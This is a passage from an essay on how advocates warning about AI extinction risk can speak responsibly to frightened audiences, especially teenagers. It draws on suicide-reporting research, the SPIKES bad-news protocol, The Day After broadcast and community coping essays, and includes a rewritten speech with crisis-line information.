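Suppose three million people watch the interview and it badly upsets one in a thousand of them, or 3,000 people. The researcher can foresee that some viewers will be badly upset, much as a drug company can foresee side effects, but she can't identify them or ask them beforehand what they want to hear. She controls little besides her own words, since a producer chooses the questions and an editor chooses the clip. If she exaggerates, she can correct herself online the next day, but most of the 3,000 will never see the correction.

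She therefore has to take care before the interview. She can put her estimate and its condition into one short sentence, which makes it harder for an editor to separate them. She can also ask the producer whether anyone who disagrees with her will appear and whether the program will tell viewers where to find help, though the producer may refuse.

The American network ABC had a similar problem in 1983 with *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the towns around it. About 100 million people watched it on November 20. ABC had distributed around half a million copies of a viewer's guide, and educators had advised parents to keep children under about 12 away from the film and to watch it with older ones. Counselors staffed telephone hotlines, and discussion groups met around the country. ABC followed the film with a live debate in which the astronomer Carl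 Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and others disagreed about nuclear weapons. Frightened viewers who stayed up for it would have learned that people were still arguing about how to prevent such an attack.

These were sensible precautions, but there is little evidence that they worked, because nobody seems to have compared viewers who used the guide or joined a discussion with similar viewers who did neither. Polls suggested that the film hardly changed Americans' opinions on nuclear policy. President Reagan, who unlike most viewers could act on his reaction, saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to prevent a nuclear war.

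An AI researcher can't copy most of this. ABC had months to prepare and controlled the whole evening. A producer may call the researcher on the afternoon of the interview, and a 20-second clip can then circulate for years with no guide or debate. ABC's viewers also knew they were watching fiction about weapons that already existed, whose effects scientists had studied in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the researcher is making a forecast about a system nobody has built. She has even more reason than ABC to let viewers hear the other side, and she may have to add it herself, for example by saying "though many of my colleagues think the risk is much lower".

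### A video maker with teenage viewers

Someone who publishes videos online can usually see roughly how old her viewers are, and they tell her in the comments how they feel. If most of them are under 18 and several write each week that they have stopped studying, she can't claim she didn't know. She writes the script, picks the title and music, and decides how often to return to the subject. She can also repair some of the damage, for example by changing a title that overstates her view or making a follow-up video for the same subscribers.

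For these reasons she owes her viewers more care than the researcher on television can give. She also has a motive to neglect them, because she earns more when more people watch. In the large international climate experiment, people were most willing to share the gloomy message.

Journalists who report on suicide have a similar problem, because some reports lead vulnerable people to imitate the death. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel. Stories about people who got through a crisis seem to do the opposite, which is called the Papageno effect. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* explains that the name comes from a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who thinks of killing himself until his friends help him find another way to cope.

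*Assessing the Use of Media Reporting Recommendations by the World Health Organization* lists several of the organization's recommendations for journalists who cover suicide. They should avoid sensational language, prominent placement and undue repetition, and should not present suicide as a solution to problems. They should also tell readers where to seek help, according to *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide*.

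None of these suicide-reporting rules covers telling people that everyone is going to die. The closest is the rule against presenting suicide as a solution. A reporter who writes as if a suicide had been inevitable may lead a reader in similar trouble to think it is their only option. A video maker who tells teenagers that they won't live to be 30 also presents death as inevitable, but nobody has shown that this does comparable harm.

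There is fairly strong evidence that suicide reporting can do harm and weaker evidence that it can help. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* cites a meta-analysis that linked reports of celebrity suicides to a 13% rise in suicides over the following month or two. *Is the narrative the message?* reports that suicides declined after reports with a coping story, increased after reports with a harmful one and hardly changed after reports with neither. It also describes a song by the rapper Logic whose title was the phone number of a crisis line. Calls to the line increased sharply, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. Other things may have changed in those weeks, so these studies can't prove that the stories saved anyone.

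A randomized trial gives better evidence about teenagers, although the effect was small. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) showed 299 people aged 14 to 19 one of two videos with the same 17-year-old boy. In one, made by high school students, he described a suicidal crisis and how a teacher, his friends and professionals had helped him through it. In the other, he talked about nutrition and keeping fit. Immediately afterward, suicidal thinking, measured on a scale from 1 to 6, was 0.09 points (about 0.12 standard deviations) lower among those who had seen the first video.

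Braun and colleagues reported that this benefit had disappeared after four weeks. Their estimate of the difference was still 0.09 points, but it was less precise (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.00), so it is unclear whether the benefit lasted. Viewers of the first video were also somewhat more willing to seek professional help four weeks later. The more they identified with the boy, the more they seemed to benefit. If identification strengthens harmful effects as well as helpful ones, a popular video maker who weeps about never growing old could affect her viewers more than a stranger would.

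She could instead interview someone who was terrified of AI, got help and now sleeps at night. The reader who burned out after "AGI Ruin" and later felt much calmer would have been a good choice, because that person still took the danger seriously and nobody would have had to pretend that AI is safe. The young people who helped design the social media campaign on suicide asked for similar material, including stories of coping, advice on helping friends and information about where to get help.

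The comparison with suicide fails in an important respect. A suicidal reader's survival depends heavily on what he does next, and a story about someone who survived shows him that survival is possible. A teenager who fears extinction can't prevent it by deciding to live, and nobody has lived through an encounter with superintelligence. Coping stories about AI can therefore show only that people can live with the fear. The advice to avoid prominence and repetition is also hard for an advocate to follow, since she wants the subject to be prominent, though she could still avoid making the same frightening video every week.

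Voluntary rules can change how people write. According to *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, the share of articles about suicide in major Toronto publications that focused on a particular person's death or crisis fell from 78% before a Canadian effort to improve reporting to 34% afterward. People who make videos about AI have no editors or professional body to promote such rules, but the larger channels could agree on a few.

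### A student organizer and a member who can't sleep

A 17-year-old member of a university AI safety group messages its organizer at two in the morning. He has read that everyone will be dead by 2030 and hasn't slept properly for a week. The organizer knows his name and can expect him to have another bad night tomorrow. She decides what the group asks him to do, and she can find out later whether talking to him helped. So she owes him more personal attention than a broadcaster could give any viewer, but she isn't a therapist and shouldn't try to act as one.

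*SPIKES—A Six-Step Protocol for Delivering Bad News* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) gives cancer doctors a method for conversations like this. It defines bad news as information that seriously worsens a person's view of his future, which a forecast of extinction does if he believes it. The table shows the six steps and how the organizer could adapt them.

| Step | What the doctor does | What the organizer could do |
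|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a private room, sits down and silences her pager | Suggests a quiet place in the daytime and lets him bring a friend |
| Perception | Asks what the patient understands about his illness | Asks what he has read and what he expects to happen |
| Invitation | Asks how much he wants to know | Asks whether he wants to discuss forecasts at all |
| Knowledge | Warns him that bad news is coming, then gives it in small pieces | Corrects mistakes, such as a belief that all experts expect extinction |
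| Emotions | Notices what he feels and responds to it | Lets him be upset without debating probabilities |
| Strategy and summary | Agrees on a plan with him | Agrees on whom he will talk to and when they will speak again |

Baile and colleagues tell doctors "before you tell, ask", because a doctor can't know how the news will affect a patient until she knows what he already believes. An organizer who knows a lot about AI will be tempted to skip the asking and start with the fourth step. The member may have misread a forecast, or he may understand it perfectly and be upset about a breakup. Asking first has become more important now that people often read bad news alone. McCollom and Tsang (2026) point out in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* that patients can see test results online before their doctor calls, and recommend asking what a patient has picked up from social media or from an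 AI system that made something up.

The protocol also tells doctors not to say "There is nothing more we can do for you", since a patient who can't be cured may still want less pain. Likewise, the organizer can't quickly make AI safe, but the member also wants to sleep, and she can help him find someone who treats insomnia and anxiety.

Training in these methods makes doctors better at giving bad news, at least in exercises. *Interventions to Improve the Breaking of Bad or Difficult News* (Johnson and Panagioti, 2018) pooled 19 comparisons with 1,322 doctors and medical students. Observers rated the trained participants 0.74 standard deviations higher on average, so a typical trained participant did better than about 77% of the untrained ones. Trained participants were also more confident, but only one of the studies measured patients' depression or anxiety. *Evaluating the effectiveness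 of the SPIKES model to break bad news* (Mahendiran, Yeung and colleagues) reviewed 37 publications on SPIKES training and also found that learners improved, but that the effect on patients still needed research. The protocol's inventors wrote that they had not derived it entirely from data.

The comparison with a doctor is weakest on the prognosis. An oncologist has scans of the patient's tumor and records of thousands of similar patients. The organizer has forecasts that put the probability of extinction anywhere from almost zero to almost one, so she must not adopt a doctor's authority along with a doctor's manner. She also wants volunteers, which a doctor doesn't, and a boy who can't sleep may agree to anything that promises relief. She should take him off the rota for a while and tell him that he can leave the group without letting anyone down.

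An organizer may be only 20 and frightened herself. If a young member mentions wanting to die, she should contact a crisis line or the emergency services and tell a responsible adult, even if he asks her to keep it secret. A group that accepts members under 18 should decide in advance which adult she calls, when parents need to know, and whether organizers may exchange private messages with minors at all, because these rules are much harder to work out during a crisis.

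### What AI risk groups offer frightened people

PauseAI's web page *The difficult psychology of existential risk* is unusually frank. It acknowledges that accepting the danger can feel like receiving a cancer diagnosis and being unable to do anything about it, and the writer admits to feeling stressed and anxious while writing. It encourages readers to write a letter, go to a protest, donate or join a community, and asserts that these actions "have a real impact". It does not say where to get help with distress, and it does not mention minors.

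PauseAI also gives advocates some questionable advice. If a listener doesn't seem to think the end of the world is a big deal, it suggests making the threat more personal by pointing out that humanity includes his friends and family, and that "All the people you care about will die." That line presents a possible outcome as certain, and an organizer might say it to someone who copes by being indifferent. On the same page, PauseAI tells advocates to be gentle with people in denial, which is good advice, but it treats disbelief mostly as a psychological problem. A listener who has thought about the arguments and found them weak would reasonably feel insulted.

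Most of the advice for people who are already distressed comes from individuals. In February 2023, two friends of the movement published essays on coping. In *A Way To Be Okay*, Duncan Sabien wrote that he thought it frighteningly likely that he would die before his child's twelfth birthday. He copes by choosing a "victory condition" he can meet whatever happens, which is to have done the best he could. If he made humanity's survival the condition, he would probably lose, mostly for reasons outside his control. He had given similar advice to middle schoolers who felt they could not be happy until a stubborn parent admitted being unfair.

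This could comfort someone who blames himself for not saving the world. It could also make a conscientious teenager feel worse, because he can always imagine having done a little more. Sabien anticipated this problem and wrote that a higher standard than one can reach was never a real option. He also conceded that many people need to hear the opposite, that they have more control than they think. Readers have to know which message they need, and people are often bad at judging that when they are exhausted.

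In *Another Way to Be Okay*, Gretta Duleba recommends grieving on purpose. She pictures in detail the future she used to expect, reminds herself that it was only a prediction, and then pictures the future she now believes in. She lets the anger and sadness build up and subside, drinks some water, rests, and gets on with her day. She also tells readers to avoid isolation, to enjoy the good hours in bad years, and to feel free to work on something unrelated to the danger, as she does by helping people with their relationships.

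Some of Duleba's advice is riskier for the young. She thought ordinary career and retirement planning was unlikely to serve people well, and suggested mixing work and play instead of waiting decades for a reward. A settled adult can take more vacations on that advice without much risk, but a 17-year-old might use it as a reason to skip his exams.

Her essay did not help everyone. One reader replied that he was still not okay. He envied his wife, who knew nothing about any of this, resented MIRI's founders for their "declarations of defeat", and thought he should leave LessWrong. Another asked whether there were any online support groups and wrote that even a simple space where people could see they weren't alone would help.

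Some support does exist. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list that people in the field updated in 2023, collects essays and advice. One entry points out that the body's alarm system prepares people for dangers they must deal with in minutes, and that feeling this alarm about AI does not help them survive. A student kept awake by fear of AI might find that useful. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, and Ivanov, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety, discuss such problems. Both call themselves doomers. A client may find it easier to talk to a therapist who doesn't dismiss the danger, but such a therapist may also be slower to notice when the client's estimate of the danger comes from illness.

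These resources mainly serve people who already belong to the community. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me* is by an outsider, a content writer prone to existential anxiety who tried ChatGPT, began to worry about her job, and then fell into the "AI safety internet rabbit hole". She asked for help on a forum where she felt out of her depth most of the time. A campaign that attracts people like her should give them a better place to get help than a debate among strangers.

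Organizers have also begun to argue against panic inside their own groups. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* describes volunteers at PauseAI US who tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, because by then they will have won or be dead. Some become so burned out that they see an advantage in dying. The author wants people in the group to support each other and live good lives during a long campaign. When a commenter objected that somebody ought to work on the possibility that AI becomes dangerous very soon, the author doubted that the people who panicked were really working on it.

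### One paragraph, rewritten

An invented example shows what an honest advocate could change. Suppose that she is speaking to American students aged 16 to 19. She is 80% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods, and she thinks there is an even chance that they will. Her overall estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, ignoring other ways that AI could cause extinction. She has written this:

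> *We have lost. None of you will grow old. I look at my little brother and I am already mourning him. Nobody is coming to save us, and all we can do now is be kind to each other and say goodbye.*

By her own estimate, it is more likely than not that her brother will survive. She could say this instead:

> *I'm frightened, and I want to tell you why. If companies build AI that beats people at nearly everything, and build it with the methods they have now, I think there's about an 80% chance that it kills everyone. I think it's a coin toss whether they do that, so I put the overall risk at about 40%. Plenty of people who know this field disagree with me. When a survey asked AI researchers about extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, the middle answer was 10%, and some think it's close to zero.*
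>
> *I used to take it for granted that my little brother would grow old. I can't anymore, and I grieve over that. You don't have to feel the same.*
>
> *On Thursday we're writing to our state senator about safety tests for new AI systems. I can't promise that it will work, but letters sometimes do. It's also fine to stay home. And if this keeps you awake, please tell someone you trust, or a doctor or school counselor. If you ever think about hurting yourself, you can call or text 988 at any hour.*

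The new version keeps her 40% and her grief, but she now grieves for the confidence she has lost instead of for a brother who is alive. It is also more frightening in one way, because the students hear a number. They can compare it with the survey and decide she is too gloomy, which they couldn't do with a farewell.

The action she suggests suits students, who can write a letter in an hour, but it would be a poor fit for an alignment researcher, who could do more, or for the boy who hasn't slept. *I am a longtime volunteer with PauseAI/PauseAI US* describes a volunteer who started by handing out flyers in Phoenix despite social anxiety, found that almost everyone was nice, and later met two state legislators and a member of Congress. People often need to start with something small enough that they aren't afraid of doing it badly.

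The rewritten speech takes well over a minute to read aloud, which is too long for television. On television she could say, "I think there's about a 40% chance that AI kills us all, because companies are racing to build something they can't control, but many experts think the chance is far lower, and governments can still stop it." If an editor cuts the second half, he shares the blame for the omission.

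An advocate who puts the risk above 95% can't honestly use her numbers. He could still tell students that he expects someone to build superintelligence and everyone to die as a result. He could also tell them that most researchers think he is wrong, and where to find help. That speech would be bleak, and he should think hard about whether to give it at a school.

### Paternalism and the right to know

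Some advocates will object that all this treats adults like children, and the history of medicine gives them a good argument. According to Baile and colleagues, most doctors between 1950 and 1970 thought it inhumane to tell patients that they had cancer. But in a survey of 1,251 Americans published in 1982, 96% said they would want to know if they had cancer, and 85% would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. Baile and colleagues also found no support for the idea that bad news always does psychological harm.

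An advocate who lowered her stated estimate from 40% to 10% to spare people's feelings would be repeating the mistake of doctors who hid diagnoses from their patients. But she can add a condition, report that experts disagree, give a phone number or ask how much people want to hear, and still treat them as adults. When doctors stopped hiding diagnoses, they also learned that some patients prefer not to know the details. Under the SPIKES protocol, doctors should respect that preference and offer to answer questions later. The reader who wanted to leave LessWrong was making a similar choice, and nobody should have pressed him to stay.

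Choosing not to hear about the danger from AI is a little less private than a patient's choice not to hear a prognosis, because citizens decide together what governments do about AI, and a voter who refuses to hear about any danger leaves that decision to others. Advocates therefore have a reason to make the basic claim widely available, but no right to press the details on someone who has asked them to stop.

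Young people have an especially strong claim to be told about the risk. A 17-year-old will soon vote and is already choosing what to study, and if the pessimists are right, he stands to lose more years of life than the adults trying to protect him. He will also find the forecasts online whether or not adults mention them, and if his teacher refuses to discuss them, he will read them with nobody to tell him that estimates differ.

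But he has a right to know the whole picture, and a speaker who gives him only the worst forecast or tells him not to worry doesn't respect that right. The argument is also weaker for younger children. An eight-year-old makes no decisions that depend on the probability of extinction, so an adult can answer her questions truthfully and briefly without volunteering a number. Parents usually know better than a visiting speaker what their children can bear, though a 17-year-old doesn't need their permission to ask a question.

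### False comfort and silence

A harder objection is that suggested actions may only soothe people. If letters to senators make no difference, an advocate who recommends them is cheering people up with a falsehood, which Yudkowsky's rules for dignified conduct forbid. Some people will also stop worrying once they have sent the letter, even though it made no one safer.

The advocate can avoid this by recommending only what she thinks is worth doing and saying how uncertain the result is. PauseAI goes too far when it promises every reader a real impact. The advocate can also separate what might help the world from what might help the listener. Sleep, company and a doctor's appointment are worth having even if every letter fails. Doctors make a similar distinction when they offer pain relief to someone they can't cure. A political task could harm the sleepless member, because he might conclude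 that everyone's survival depends on how well he does it.

Others may decide it is safer to say nothing. Psychologists who studied the reluctance to pass on bad news, which they called the MUM effect, found that it was strongest when the other person already seemed upset. They explained it partly by the messenger's anxiety and her fear that people would think badly of her. So an advocate who keeps quiet for the sake of anxious listeners may be protecting herself. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried.

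If the danger is real, silence leaves people unable to prepare for it or vote on it. Silence can also isolate people who already know about it. The reader who envied his wife had apparently never told her what he was afraid of, and someone on the forum hoped he had at least one person he could talk to without worrying about harming them. Yudkowsky was therefore right to keep speaking plainly even though some people might panic, but he could have told them where to find help.
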